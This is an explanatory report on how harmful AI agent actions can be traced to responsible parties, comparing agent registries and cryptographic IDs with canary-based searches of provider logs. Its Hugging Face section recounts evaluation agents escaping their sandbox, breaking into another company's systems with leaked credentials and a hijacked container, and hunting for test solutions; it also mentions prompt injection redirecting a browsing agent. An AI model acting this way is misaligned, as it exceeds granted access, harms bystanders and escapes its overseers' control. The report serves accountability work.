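# Tracing AI incidents to those responsible: advance registration compared with investigation after the fact

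## Who must be identified after an AI incident, and who holds the evidence

Attribution means linking an AI system's harmful output or action to the person or organisation responsible for it. The output may be a forged image or a fraudulent message. The action may come from an AI agent, a program that uses a language model and tools such as a browser, a telephone line or a code interpreter to carry out a task over many steps without a person approving each one. Victims can often describe the harm in detail but can seldom tell whose system caused it.

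There are two broad ways to identify those responsible for an AI incident. One is to record models, deployments and agents in advance, together with the people behind them. The other is to work back from the incident through logs and traces. Either way, investigators have to establish the same chain linking the incident to those responsible.

### The chain from the act to the responsible party

The chain has four links:

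1. from the act to the agent or model that carried it out;
2. from the agent or model to an account or a deployment, meaning one particular installation that someone set running;
3. from the account or deployment to a legal person, either a human being or an organisation that a court can summon;
4. from that legal person to the party the law holds responsible, who may be someone else.

The account behind an AI agent is easily confused with the person who deployed it. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) give what they believe is the first formal treatment of attribution for agents. Their abstract defines attribution as linking an agent's behaviour to the account responsible for the underlying model calls, while their main text defines it as finding the operator who deployed the agent. The two definitions usually lead to the same person, but when someone has stolen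 the account, shares it, or opened it under a false name, investigators can identify the right account and still name the wrong person.

An investigation stalls when nothing connects the incident to the person responsible. Chocron and colleagues describe a badly configured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service and slows it for everyone else. The company sees the traffic and can presumably block it, but nothing in the traffic identifies the account behind the agent. The owner, who meant no harm and might have fixed the fault in minutes, never hears about it. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, present a different problem. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, point out that people can use and modify such models without oversight by the original developer.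 An investigator could therefore identify the model without learning who ran it.

A wrong link is worse in one respect, because the inquiry continues and ends with the wrong party. Suppose a browsing agent reads a web page on which an attacker has planted an instruction, and begins sending private data to the attacker. Chocron and colleagues write that the operator's account remains responsible for the session, while the attacker is the proximate cause. Investigators still need to find the account so they can stop the agent there. But if they also treat the account holder as the culprit, they blame someone the attacker used.

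Human attackers also hide behind other people's accounts and machines, and Chocron and colleagues concede that the difficulty is not unique to agents. But agents act faster, operate across many outside systems at once, and can cause harm that no operator intended.

### Six roles and the records that go with them

The evidence for the four links rarely sits in one place. Six roles matter, and the table gives the records that each normally holds.

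| Role | Who it is | Records it normally holds |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model | Model versions, test results, licences; little about later use of an open-weight model |
| Provider | Hosts the model and runs it for customers | Input, output, time, session and account for each call; billing details |
| Operator | Sets up and runs the agent or application | Instructions, tool settings, logs of the agent's actions |
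| User | Makes requests of the agent or application | Their own messages and their account with the operator |
| Principal | The legal person on whose behalf the agent acts | Contracts, authorisations, payments |
| Affected party | Suffers the harm | Network traffic, source accounts and addresses, messages received, damaged files |

One party can fill several roles. For example, a clinic that sets up its own booking agent is both operator and principal. Its patients are users, and the company whose model it rents is the provider and perhaps also the developer.

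The two most useful sets of records, the provider's and the affected party's, barely overlap. Chocron and colleagues call this the observability gap. The provider can see each model call and the account that made it, but not what the agent then did. The affected party, or an authority acting for it, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, can see what the agent did but not the model calls behind it, so neither side can trace the act to an account on its own.

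### Two approaches to closing the gap

Advance registration means compiling a register of models, deployments or agents before any incident, with a named party for each entry. An agent might carry an agent ID that an affected party could look up. Investigation after the fact requires no enrolment. Investigators gather the affected party's evidence and ask a provider to look for a match in its logs. They may plant a canary, a distinctive signal in content the agent reads that the provider can then search for, or they may check an output for a watermark, a statistical pattern the provider added during generation.

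Registration and investigation both need records made before the inquiry. A provider that deletes its logs after a day cannot help investigate a fraud from the week before, and nobody can watermark a message that has already been sent. A register records identity before harm occurs, and its rules determine whether the public, a regulator or others can read it. With investigation, the provider keeps the account-linked logs, outsiders learn nothing until an incident gives them grounds to ask, and someone must then work out the identity.

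The distinction between advance registration and investigation after the fact is less sharp in practice than in the definitions. A provider's billing file usually contains a name and a payment card long before an incident, which makes it a kind of private register, though the provider may never have checked the name against an official document. A sealed register combines the two approaches, since the registrar records a verified identity in advance but discloses the link from agent to person only under legal process.

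### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

The best-documented case of attribution for an AI agent so far involved no register or canary. In July 2026, agents from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running its models through ExploitGym, a test of how well an agent can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and went looking for the test's solutions, which they inferred Hugging Face might host. OpenAI describes their actions as unintended.

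Hugging Face knew almost nothing about its attacker when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16. By then, the company had contained the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and analysed a log of more than 17,000 events. It had worked out which weaknesses the attacker used and which credentials it touched, and had concluded that an autonomous agent system carried out the attack, apparently one built on a framework for security research. But it did not know which model powered the agents, or even whether that was a hosted model with its safeguards broken or an open-weight model with none.

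Few victims would have a record this good. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on July 27, gives a fuller account. According to its summary, reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company reconstructed about 17,600 actions taken between July 9 and July 13. The key material came from an outside code sandbox, owned by neither company, which the agents had taken over and used as their base. While fighting the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the sandbox, then matched them with records from its own platform. Hugging Face therefore held part of the agents' command history but still could not name their operator on July 16.

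Investigators who traced only the source accounts would have identified bystanders, whose only part in the incident was having leaked credentials or a poorly secured application. OpenAI's later technical report explains that one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with other agents. The agents' outside base was a container rented by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. They stored payloads and credentials in an account belonging to a user of another service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1.

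OpenAI, by contrast, had the models, the records of the evaluation runs and the logs of Artifactory, the internal package store through which the agents had reached the internet. But it did not know that these had anything to do with Hugging Face. On July 17, after learning of the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

Two days later, at 12:03 UTC on July 19, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory roles, and staff connected it to an ExploitGym run. The alert concerned agents' activity on OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI says this activity did not contribute to the Hugging Face compromise, and nothing at the time suggested the two were related.

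By analyzing a file stored with Organization 1, OpenAI's security team identified the single account that the agents were using there. Among the files preserved from that account, the team found Hugging Face credentials, and on July 20 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response, and that its investigation had also found OpenAI's Artifactory hostname and the same Organization 1 account. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a reconstruction from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, places the recognition that the two investigations were connected in this exchange. OpenAI publicly named its models the next day.

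The three matches differ in strength. Two unrelated intruders can pick up the same leaked credential, and OpenAI wrote only that the overlap made it "possible" that both companies were looking at one incident. The hostname is stronger evidence because it belonged to a server inside OpenAI's research environment. The shared storage account tied the two sets of evidence to one staging area. Together the matches are convincing, but nobody had designed them for identification, and Chocron and colleagues observe that Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic and ask it to intervene.

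OpenAI recognised the agents as its own a week after the last action in Hugging Face's reconstruction. That depended on an alert about something else and on the company's willingness to come forward. A criminal operator would have had no reason to do so. The case was also simpler than most in one way, because OpenAI was developer, provider and operator at once, so recognising the agents established both the second and third links. If the agents had belonged to one of its customers, OpenAI would still have had to find the right account and then the person behind it.

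Even the first link depended partly on evidence that OpenAI held. In its July 21 statement, OpenAI (2026) attributed the intrusion to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model. A week later it clarified that the second was an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. According to the technical report that followed, agents running the prototype carried out the main compromise, while GPT-5.6 Sol agents took actions such as repeating one of the exploits on a different server and reading ten protected rows of a dataset. Hugging Face probably could not have drawn that distinction from its own evidence. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants OpenAI to release complete traces of the models' activity, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. OpenAI did bring in the security company CrowdStrike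 to validate key findings, and it worked with METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, on an outside assessment of the models' behaviour. But OpenAI still holds the fullest record, even though its own conduct is in question.

The fourth link is still open. On September 29 a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in California. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports the suit's central claim, that OpenAI is responsible for its agents' conduct, and its allegation that employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or wilful blindness. The complaint names two defendants, OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation, so the name "OpenAI" does not yet settle which legal person is responsible. According to *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the suit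 relies on a California law, in force since January, that bars a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. That law does not obviously establish the knowledge that the complaint alleges under the state's computer crime statute. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

Public authorities have also acted. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. In early December the European Union was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, another AI developer, about intrusions by their agents, and formal proceedings could open that month, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). While the operator was unknown, no one could have addressed a subpoena or a complaint to it.

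### Four tests

Any method of attribution faces four tests, and the Hugging Face case bears on each of them.

The first is coverage, the range of incidents a method can trace. An internal prototype might not appear in any register of deployed systems, and a model run on the operator's own machine leaves no provider log. Resistance to evasion is separate from coverage and means how much effort, money or capability someone must give up to defeat the method on purpose. OpenAI was not trying to hide, so its case is weak evidence about resistance to evasion.

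The privacy test is about people who did nothing wrong, such as customers whose conversations fall within a log search, hobbyists listed in a register, or users whose leaked credentials the agents picked up. The last test is how useful the evidence is in legal proceedings. A register entry or a forensic match may justify a subpoena but be far from enough to prove who is liable.

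## The case for registering models, deployments and agents in advance

When Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion, it could not say whose agents had carried it out. People who favour registration want a name and a contact on file before an agent does anything. They disagree about what to register and whether the law should require it, but most start from the fact that a court cannot order anyone to pay for damage, or to stop causing it, until somebody has identified a defendant.

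### Why identify agents before they cause harm

Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, argues that tort, contract and agency law depend on conditions that are missing when an AI agent acts. Someone must be able to identify who was responsible, trace what caused the harm and establish on whose authority the agent acted. Where money or serious risk is involved, the law also requires funds to pay claims and a procedure for settling them. Rewriting liability rules would not by itself meet any of these conditions.

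*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the problem with a story set in 2030. A user agrees to let Claude, Anthropic's AI model, speed up a slow home internet connection. Claude spawns seventeen copies. Some consult an analysis service built on another company's model, and a group of small open-source Qwen agents surveys nearby access points. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. According to the logs, something calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the routes, but nobody claims it, and the Qwen agents no longer exist. Lawyers could argue about whether the user, a developer or an outside mapping service was negligent, but they could not get far without knowing which AI agent did what, and for whom.

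Wrongdoers have long hidden behind shell companies and stolen cards, but both take some effort. Arbel and colleagues reckon that starting a new instance of a model is "millions of times easier" than stealing a human identity or creating a corporate one. The figure is rhetorical, but starting an instance does take less effort. They point to Kimi K2.5, a model that its developer says can direct up to 100 sub-agents on one task. They also argue that even honest users have a reason to stay hard to trace, because anyone who runs an agent risks liability for what it does.

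Agents also work across organisations that do not share records. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a fraudster whose agent creates several sub-agents, perhaps through different providers, to make scam calls. Under the paper's proposal, every sub-agent gives the telephone company an ID that names its provider and links to the ID of the agent that created it. The telephone company stores this ID with its record of the call. When victims complain, the police follow the links from the sub-agents to the agent that created them, then ask the providers, with a warrant if necessary, to identify its user.

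Existing identifiers are rarely enough to trace an incident to those responsible. An API token, the code a program presents to use an online service, usually identifies a customer only to that service. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) notes that internet addresses change and that several users can share one.

Chan and colleagues suggest in their 2024 paper that IDs might save time rather than make an impossible investigation possible, because police could ask internet companies to trace the scam calls by address. The Hugging Face intrusion is a reason to think address tracing is less useful than that, because the agents were operating from a hijacked container that belonged to a bystander. But the intrusion also complicates the case for registration, since those agents used other people's leaked credentials, and an agent passing as an ordinary user has no reason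 to show an ID.

The argument is stronger for accidents. Chan and colleagues describe a recommendation agent that malfunctions and, unnoticed by its user, starts spamming discussion forums and overloading web services. Each service can cancel the agent's token or block its address, but the agent can then move on to a service that hasn't blocked it. If the agent carries an ID, all the services can report that ID to the same provider, which can investigate, shut the agent down and tell the user without anyone having to prove fault or go to court. An ID would also have helped with the runaway price-monitoring agent described earlier.

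This only works if somebody answers, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that providers might not. A contact for urgent cases needs to be someone who can turn the agent off. The address of a company's registered office is good enough for serving a lawsuit but not much use when an agent has to be stopped at night.

### What a register could list

A proposed register could list models, deployments or individual agents. Each type would record different information and help trace different parts of the chain from the act to the responsible party.

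| What the entry covers | Typical contents | What it links |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Developer, version, licence, test results, known incidents | A known model to its developer, but not to whoever ran it |
| Deployment | Operator, emergency contact, model used, purpose, hosting company | A known deployment to a legal person |
| Agent or instance | Identifier, public key, provider or operator, permissions, parent agent | An act to an agent and its deployment; also to a legal person if a registrar has verified one |

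Chan and colleagues compare an agent's ID to the tail number of a particular Boeing 747, which leads to that aircraft's maintenance and incident history. A registry entry for a model is more like a file on the 747 in general. It would help an investigator who suspects a defect that every copy shares, but thousands of customers may be running the same model, so the entry wouldn't show whose copy was involved.

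More information about models would not change this. After a workshop of 25 people from AI companies, universities, standards bodies and elsewhere, Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) proposed "model deployment cards" in the online magazine *AI Frontiers*. These are periodic reports on how a company's models behave after release, with figures on misuse, incidents reported to the police and agents' attempts to escape. Regulators might learn from such a report that escapes were becoming common, but a victim could not use it to find out whose agent had escaped.

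A deployment entry does lead to an operator. The clinic with the booking agent, for instance, could file one entry listing its name, a staff contact and the model it rents. That entry would cover every conversation the agent has, so it would take little work to keep up to date. But a patient or another company would still need a reference to the entry in the agent's messages, and the entry would not show which of the agent's thousands of conversations went wrong.

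Chan and colleagues propose giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, which they define, roughly, as one user's session with the system, including the history of that session. They chose this unit because two sessions with the same model can behave very differently if the users gave different instructions or an attacker hijacked one of them. Their suggested identifier has two parts, one for the system and one for the instance. They would attach to it the system card (the developer's account of the system and its tests), a database of incidents, and the IDs of any parent and child instances.

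This bookkeeping is difficult for software that anyone can copy. Chan and colleagues suggest that a user who reloads a saved session should keep the old ID, because the session's past incidents still matter. A user who regenerates an answer and continues from there has created a new branch, which needs a new ID linked to the old one. A system that someone has fine-tuned, or trained further, needs a new system identifier. Anyone can break the chain of IDs by manually copying the text of one session into another. Hadfield and colleagues want an ID protocol that could handle agents that exist for 20 milliseconds or for 20 years. A central office could hardly process a form for each short-lived agent, so it is more plausible for the registrar to record the operator once and for the operator's software to issue identifiers to its own agents.

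An entry at any level can also be false. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* therefore treats identity binding as a separate task, which involves authenticating a legal identity and then linking it to an agent or its actions. If the registrar skips authentication, applicants can register under false names. The registrar does not have to publish the authenticated name and could disclose it only to authorised parties.

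Binding also does not settle who is liable. Chan and his co-authors give the example of an employee who uses an agent, a manager who reviews its actions and the company that employs them both, all of whom might bear some responsibility. The "agent profile" that Hadfield and colleagues propose would help because it has separate fields for the agent's principal, its permissions and who approved them. A court would still have to decide who is liable, but it would have a record of the agent's authority made before the dispute.

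### How an agent proves a registered identity

An identifier by itself proves very little, since any program can copy one into a message. The usual remedy is a digital signature, a technique that browsers also rely on to check a website's identity. For a registered agent, the process would go roughly as follows:

1. The operator generates a key pair, two mathematically related numbers. The private key, which the operator keeps secret, creates signatures. The public key, which anyone may have, checks them. The scheme is secure only as long as nobody can work out the private key from the public one.
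2. The registrar verifies who the operator is and records the public key in the operator's entry. It then issues a credential, a statement bearing the registrar's own signature that this key belongs to this entry. The credential may carry an expiry date and limits on what the agent can do.
3. When the agent contacts a service, its software signs the request with the private key and sends the credential along. The signature should cover the content of the request, the time and the service's address, so that nobody can alter the request or replay it later somewhere else.
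4. The receiving service checks the signature against the public key, confirms that the registrar issued the credential and has not withdrawn it, and makes sure that the request falls within the agent's permissions. It keeps the signed request in case of a dispute.
5. If someone steals the key, or the agent misbehaves, the operator or registrar revokes the credential. Services that check the register will then refuse it.

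None of this requires new technology. Arbel and colleagues estimate that a check against a national registry would take 100 to 300 milliseconds, and note that browsers already verify websites in a similar way billions of times a day.

The operator's main agent can give its sub-agents tokens, which are narrower credentials limited by time or task, instead of sharing its private key. In the home internet story, one copy of Claude might hold a token to inspect network settings without changing them, while another might hold one to spend up to $100. Each token leads back to the master key, so an investigator who has a signed request can trace the delegation to the registered owner, even if the sub-agent stopped running months ago. This requires the registrar to keep revoked keys on file, with the dates they were valid.

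Chan and colleagues consider three ways to cheat such a system. An attacker could alter an ID on its way to the service, forge an ID in someone else's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Ordinary web encryption protects against the first, and signatures make IDs hard to forge. It is harder to prevent someone from attaching a genuine ID to the wrong agent. Signing each request ties the request to a private key, but that key is usually just a file, so its owner can lose it or share it with someone else.

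One response is to put the key in hardware. *Agent Identity Registry* (2026), a draft in the Internet Engineering Task Force's document series and not an adopted standard, proposes keys that a manufacturer builds into a security chip or smart card and that nobody can extract or copy. Someone who wanted a hundred fake identities would have to buy a hundred devices, which makes mass fraud more expensive. But the key only identifies the device that signed a request. The registrar still has to find out who owns the device, and the owner may be a front for somebody else.

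A valid signature proves only that the request came from something with access to the key. If an attacker hijacks a registered agent, the agent will sign the attacker's requests, and they will pass every check. The signature also doesn't show which model was running. For reasons like these, Chan and colleagues warn against treating an ID as the sole or conclusive evidence in an investigation. They worry that people will trust a weak ID system too much and accuse innocent users who lack the expertise to show where it went wrong.

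Revocation blocks an agent only from services that check the register. The agent's program keeps running and can still approach services that do not check. Stopping the program is up to whoever controls the machine, so fast shutdown depends at least as much on the telephone number in the register entry as on the cryptography.

### When to ask for an ID, and who should insist

People need identification to open a bank account but not to pay for something in cash. Hadfield and colleagues would treat agents similarly, requiring more information as the consequences grow. An agent opening a bank account, renting AI chips or synthesising biological materials might have to supply information beyond its ID. For a routine transaction, the other party could ignore identity or just confirm that the agent has a registered identifier.

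Chan and colleagues had drawn a similar line in 2024, singling out large financial transactions and services that let an AI system contact people. But they recommended only "limited experimentation" and wanted services to stay open to agents without IDs, perhaps with a cap on the number of requests. Agents were far less capable and far less common then. Hadfield and colleagues cite a July 2026 report by Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic. The report found that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human and that requests from AI agents had risen by over 1,700%. The growth in agents' requests is the more relevant number, because much non-human traffic comes from ordinary software that nobody proposes to register.

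People disagree about whether registration can spread without a legal duty to register. Hadfield and colleagues think industry could begin with existing and proposed standards, without new legislation or a new government body. Werbach proposes three tiers of registration, with legal benefits to attract registrants. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration adds defined attributes and confers legal protections, with limited liability among the incentives. Full registration also requires the registrant to post a surety bond, which is money or a guarantee available to pay claims, and to accept a contract for resolving disputes. Werbach expects the resulting information to make an insurance market possible, and insurance to encourage more registration. The bond is useful because identifying the responsible person does little for a victim if that person has no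 money.

Arbel and colleagues agree that a registry would generate demand but doubt that demand will be enough. A business can refuse to deal with an unregistered agent, but a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle had no such choice. Deceptive agents can present false credentials. Some customers, such as money launderers, prefer an anonymous counterparty, and many respectable businesses would rather not check, because checking costs money and a business that never checked can plead ignorance. Arbel and colleagues therefore want to require agents that take economically significant actions to carry registered credentials, and businesses to verify those credentials or risk sharing liability for the harm. They accept that a lighter version could cover only high-risk fields such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

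Their point about strangers is hard to answer with incentives alone. There is also some evidence that voluntary schemes attract the wrong members. Chan and his co-authors cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Edelman found in 2009 that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without. An untrustworthy business has more to gain from a certificate, so a registrar that checks nothing may help the people it was supposed to expose.

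A legal duty faces a different problem, because a service has to recognise an agent before it can ask for an ID. In 2024 Chan and colleagues suggested CAPTCHAs, the tests websites use to tell people from machines, as a stopgap, but in 2025 *Infrastructure for AI Agents* described them as unreliable. If an agent can use a website exactly as a person does, the service must either ask everyone for identification or let some unregistered agents through.

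The 2025 paper's alternative is to build separate "agent channels", interfaces designed for agents, and make them faster and less restricted than the human version of the site. Registered agents would then have a practical reason to declare themselves, although an agent with something to hide could still use the human version. A service could also close the agent channel during an emergency without locking out human customers.

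### "Thin" and "thick" identity

The discussion so far has been about tying each action of an AI to some human principal, which Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identity. They think it is necessary but insufficient. "Thick" identity means a durable identifier that picks out one AI agent with stable, coherent goals, so that the law can impose consequences on the agent itself.

When a shop employee goes on a violent rampage, the employer may deserve blame if a manager ordered it or ignored obvious warnings. Often, though, the employer could not have known, while the employee could have prevented the harm by not attacking anyone, so the law punishes the employee. Arbel and colleagues argue that the owner of an AI agent will often be in the employer's position. The owner can choose a good model and give careful instructions, yet still fail to foresee most of the agent's decisions. If a penalty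 makes it harder for the agent to achieve its goals, a competent agent should avoid the conduct that brings the penalty. The argument does not require the agent to be conscious or have feelings.

But the penalty has to fall on the right agent, and it is not obvious what counts as one. The seventeen copies of Claude might share a goal and amount to a single agent, or each might pursue only its own task. An agent can also receive new weights, instructions and memories until little of the original remains.

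One proposal would create a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its founders would have to disclose who owns it, and an AI manager would receive its master key. Any action signed with that key, or with a token derived from it, would legally count as the A-corp's own. The A-corp could not plead that a sub-agent had exceeded its instructions, as a company sometimes can when an employee misbehaves.

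This would settle in advance much of the last step in tracing an incident, which is getting from the identified person to the party the law holds responsible. The A-corp would pay any damages from its own assets, and the owners could lose what they had invested. Courts could reach the owners' personal wealth in some circumstances, such as when they had given the company too little money for its risks or used it to conceal a fraud.

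Thick identity is supposed to emerge from the A-corp's need for money and computing power. If an AI manager shares its key with an AI that has different goals, the company's assets may be spent on those goals or lost in a lawsuit. Careful managers will therefore grant narrow permissions and watch how other AIs use them. Companies with careless managers will fail. Over time, the authors expect, the surviving A-corps will behave like single agents with coherent goals, and outsiders will not need to know how many AIs each one contains.

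That is a prediction about an economy that does not exist yet, and it assumes that AI managers will protect their companies' assets consistently and that agents cannot easily get computing power elsewhere. The narrower goal of attribution depends on the registry, the keys and the disclosure of owners, which a legislature could adopt without creating a new kind of company. Hadfield and colleagues similarly doubt that legal personhood is necessary for accountability, since courts can already apply tort, property and corporate law to the people behind an agent. They also warn that owners could use personhood to shift liability onto the agent.

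Limited liability makes that worry concrete, because an owner could put a risky agent into a company with almost no money. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can become more willing to hold owners personally liable, and that legislatures could abolish the limit if experience shows the need.

Their proposal is less clear about how public the owners' names should be. They want A-corps to disclose their owners and to record changes of ownership publicly. But they also compare the credential to a credit card, where the merchant sees a valid card and the bank reveals who holds it only if legal process compels it to. With a public list of owners, any merchant could look up the name, so a legislature would have to choose between the two approaches.

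### Estonia's agent code and other official plans

Estonia has taken a step towards putting registration into law. On June 16, 2026, Prime Minister Kristen Michal announced that he had approved an advisory council's proposal for a digital identity for AI agents, which he called a world first, according to ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026). The Estonian Government's announcement, *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents*, emphasises limited powers. A person or company should be able to let an agent only view data, only prepare a document, or act within a spending limit, without giving it access to everything.

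The draft law that followed was narrower than the original plan, which would have let individuals and companies each register several agents. It would let only individuals register, with one agent each, and the government will see how that works before going further, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). A shared register would link each agent code to a person, so that authorities could check on whose behalf an agent was acting.

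Other public bodies had 12 days to respond to the draft, according to Деловые ведомости's *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026). Cybernetica, an IT company that helped to design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of criticism calling the proposal incomplete, contradictory and potentially dangerous, and advised ministries not to approve the text as written. No ministry had approved it by the deadline, and the State Chancellery was the only government body that did approve it.

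Arne Ansper, Cybernetica's development manager, objected that registration alone would not make an agent secure. The agent would also have to prove its identity and sign its actions about as securely as citizens do with Estonia's ID card or mobile signing apps. Otherwise, he warned, people might give broad authority to agents with weaker security than their own, which would lower overall protection. A code in a register gives the operator an entry, but the service receiving the agent's request still has no signature to check. Estonia's data protection regulator has also questioned what an entry could prove, according to the news site ComplexDiscovery.

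The economy minister, Liina Vahtras, replied that the codes would not give AI agents identities of their own, but would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. This is more modest than the "digital identity" announced in June, and it does not resolve Ansper's objection, because a service can only make the distinction reliably if it can tell a genuine code from a copied one. A separate state project, which the Estonian Information System Authority describes in *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, may provide some of what is missing. It includes ways for public services to verify an agent's authority and trace its actions.

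The cabinet nonetheless approved the bill on November 12 as an amendment to the Public Information Act (Teige, *Estonia’s Code for AI*, 2026). The bill's stated purpose had grown again by then. Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026) reports that the code is meant to show whether a person or an agent acted, and to ensure that agents' actions are safe, controllable and tied to a specific person. A register can help tie actions to a person, but safety and control depend on what the agent can do and who monitors it. The bill still needed parliament's approval, and there was no sign of a vote by early December.

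In the United States, a bill from Senator Mark Warner addresses a federal registry of trusted agents. On May 29, Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill to create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents, and Hadfield and colleagues report that Delaware introduced a proposal for a similar entity in July. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib welcome the Argentine bill's rule that a company must answer with its assets for harm its agents cause. But they point out that the bill provides no registry of agents, no keys and no disclosure of the company's ultimate owners. It requires the company to declare its automation in its charter and put "Automatizada" in its name, but neither would help a victim identify the company whose agent caused the harm.

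## The case for tracing after the fact through provider logs

Registration plans like Estonia's work only if operators enrol their agents and the agents then show their identifiers. People who favour tracing after the fact think much of this effort is unnecessary, because the company that hosts an agent's model already keeps a record of who used it. Nobody has to consult that record until an agent causes harm, when an investigator can ask the company to find the account behind the agent.

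### Why the provider's logs are a good place to look

An operator controls an agent's instructions, its tools and the machine it runs on, but usually rents the model. Each time the agent decides what to do next, its software sends text to the provider, which returns an answer and logs the exchange against an account. Chocron and colleagues base their proposal on this dependence. Renting spares operators the cost and engineering work of running a model themselves, and gives them immediate access to the strongest models. The argument also covers many open-weight models, because operators often use them through hosting companies with their own customer accounts, such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI.

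Criminals rent access to hosted models for the same reasons other customers do. Chocron and colleagues point to a lone operator who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, together with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. Each provider would have held records only of its own model's use, so an investigator might have had to combine them. Chocron and colleagues also mention voice-agent platforms, which give scammers most of what they need by connecting hosted models to telephone lines.

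Tracing can also reach agents whose operators would never register them. Even if a fraudster's agent shows no ID, it must send text to the provider to use a rented model. Honest operators don't have to do anything unless one of their agents is involved in an incident.

The account sometimes belongs to an intermediary rather than the operator. Suppose the clinic had bought its booking agent from a software company that rents the model. The provider's log would lead to the software company, which would then have to work out which of its customers was involved.

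Finding the right log entry is harder because the victim and the provider see different evidence. A large provider may have served millions of sessions on the afternoon when a victim received harassing messages.

### How the canary protocol works

Chocron and colleagues propose placing a canary, something the provider can search for, where the agent will encounter it. The two kinds they describe differ in how the provider finds them.

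An exact-text, or "lexical", canary is a distinctive string, such as the reference code RMA-7T4Q19 in a customer support message. If the agent's software passes the message to the model, the code appears in the provider's log and an ordinary text search will find it. But the string has to arrive intact, and it may not, even when nobody is trying to hide. A voice agent's speech recognition may mistranscribe a code, and a browsing agent may summarise a page before passing it to the model. An agent on a long task may also replace old messages with shorter paraphrases.

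A "semantic" canary survives such processing better because it depends on the content's meaning or organisation. For example, a caller might sound angry or keep steering the conversation towards a particular topic, or a web page might have a certain purpose, layout and style. The provider detects these properties with a classifier, a small model trained to judge whether each one is present. One property is not enough to identify anyone, since many callers sound angry, so the protocol uses several at once.

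Suppose a police fraud unit is exchanging messages with a scam agent while posing as a victim. The protocol would go like this:

1. The unit draws up a list of *n* properties that could plausibly appear in such a conversation. In the paper's conversation experiment, *n* is 30.
2. It chooses *k* of them at random and keeps the choice secret.
3. It writes messages that show the chosen properties, sends them to the agent and notes the time.
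4. It sends each participating provider the *k* properties, a threshold *m* and a narrow time window around the moment when the agent read the messages. The window has to be wide enough to allow for queues and for clocks that disagree.
5. The provider checks every session that was active in the window and lists those that contain at least *m* of the *k* properties, with the best matches first.
6. The provider's staff review the list. They can warn a customer or suspend an account themselves, or pass the result to the police for investigation under legal process.

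For an exact-text canary, *k* and *m* are usually both 1, and the classifier is unnecessary.

Requiring several properties at once makes an accidental match much less likely. Suppose each property appears in 10% of ordinary conversations, independently of the others. A search for one property would wrongly match one conversation in ten, while a search for at least three out of five would match fewer than one in a hundred. A search usually requires fewer than all *k* properties because the classifier sometimes misses one, and the agent's software may lose one before it reaches the model.

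Real properties are not independent. For example, an angry caller may also tend to write short sentences. Chocron and colleagues therefore measure the false positive rate instead of deriving it. They also look for properties that are about equally common. A language model suggests candidates, and Claude labels which ones appear in 500 ordinary examples. The researchers then discard the very rare properties, which would make a planted message conspicuous, and the very common ones, which would do little to narrow the search.

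If an agent accepts contact, police can send it the signals directly, for example by replying to a scammer's text message or ringing a voice agent's number. If it only makes contact itself, they have to guess where it will go next and plant canaries there. This is feasible when the agent keeps returning to one victim or works through a company's staff list, but much less so when police know only that it prefers a certain type of target. A planted file or page can send an alert when opened, so police know what time to search for in the provider logs. If they guess wrong about where the agent will go, it never reads the canary and they learn nothing, but they are not led to an innocent customer.

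The protocol also depends on the provider to search its logs honestly, accept requests only from authorised bodies, keep a record of those requests and say nothing to the customer under investigation. But because the search takes place inside the company, the police never see the contents of unrelated sessions.

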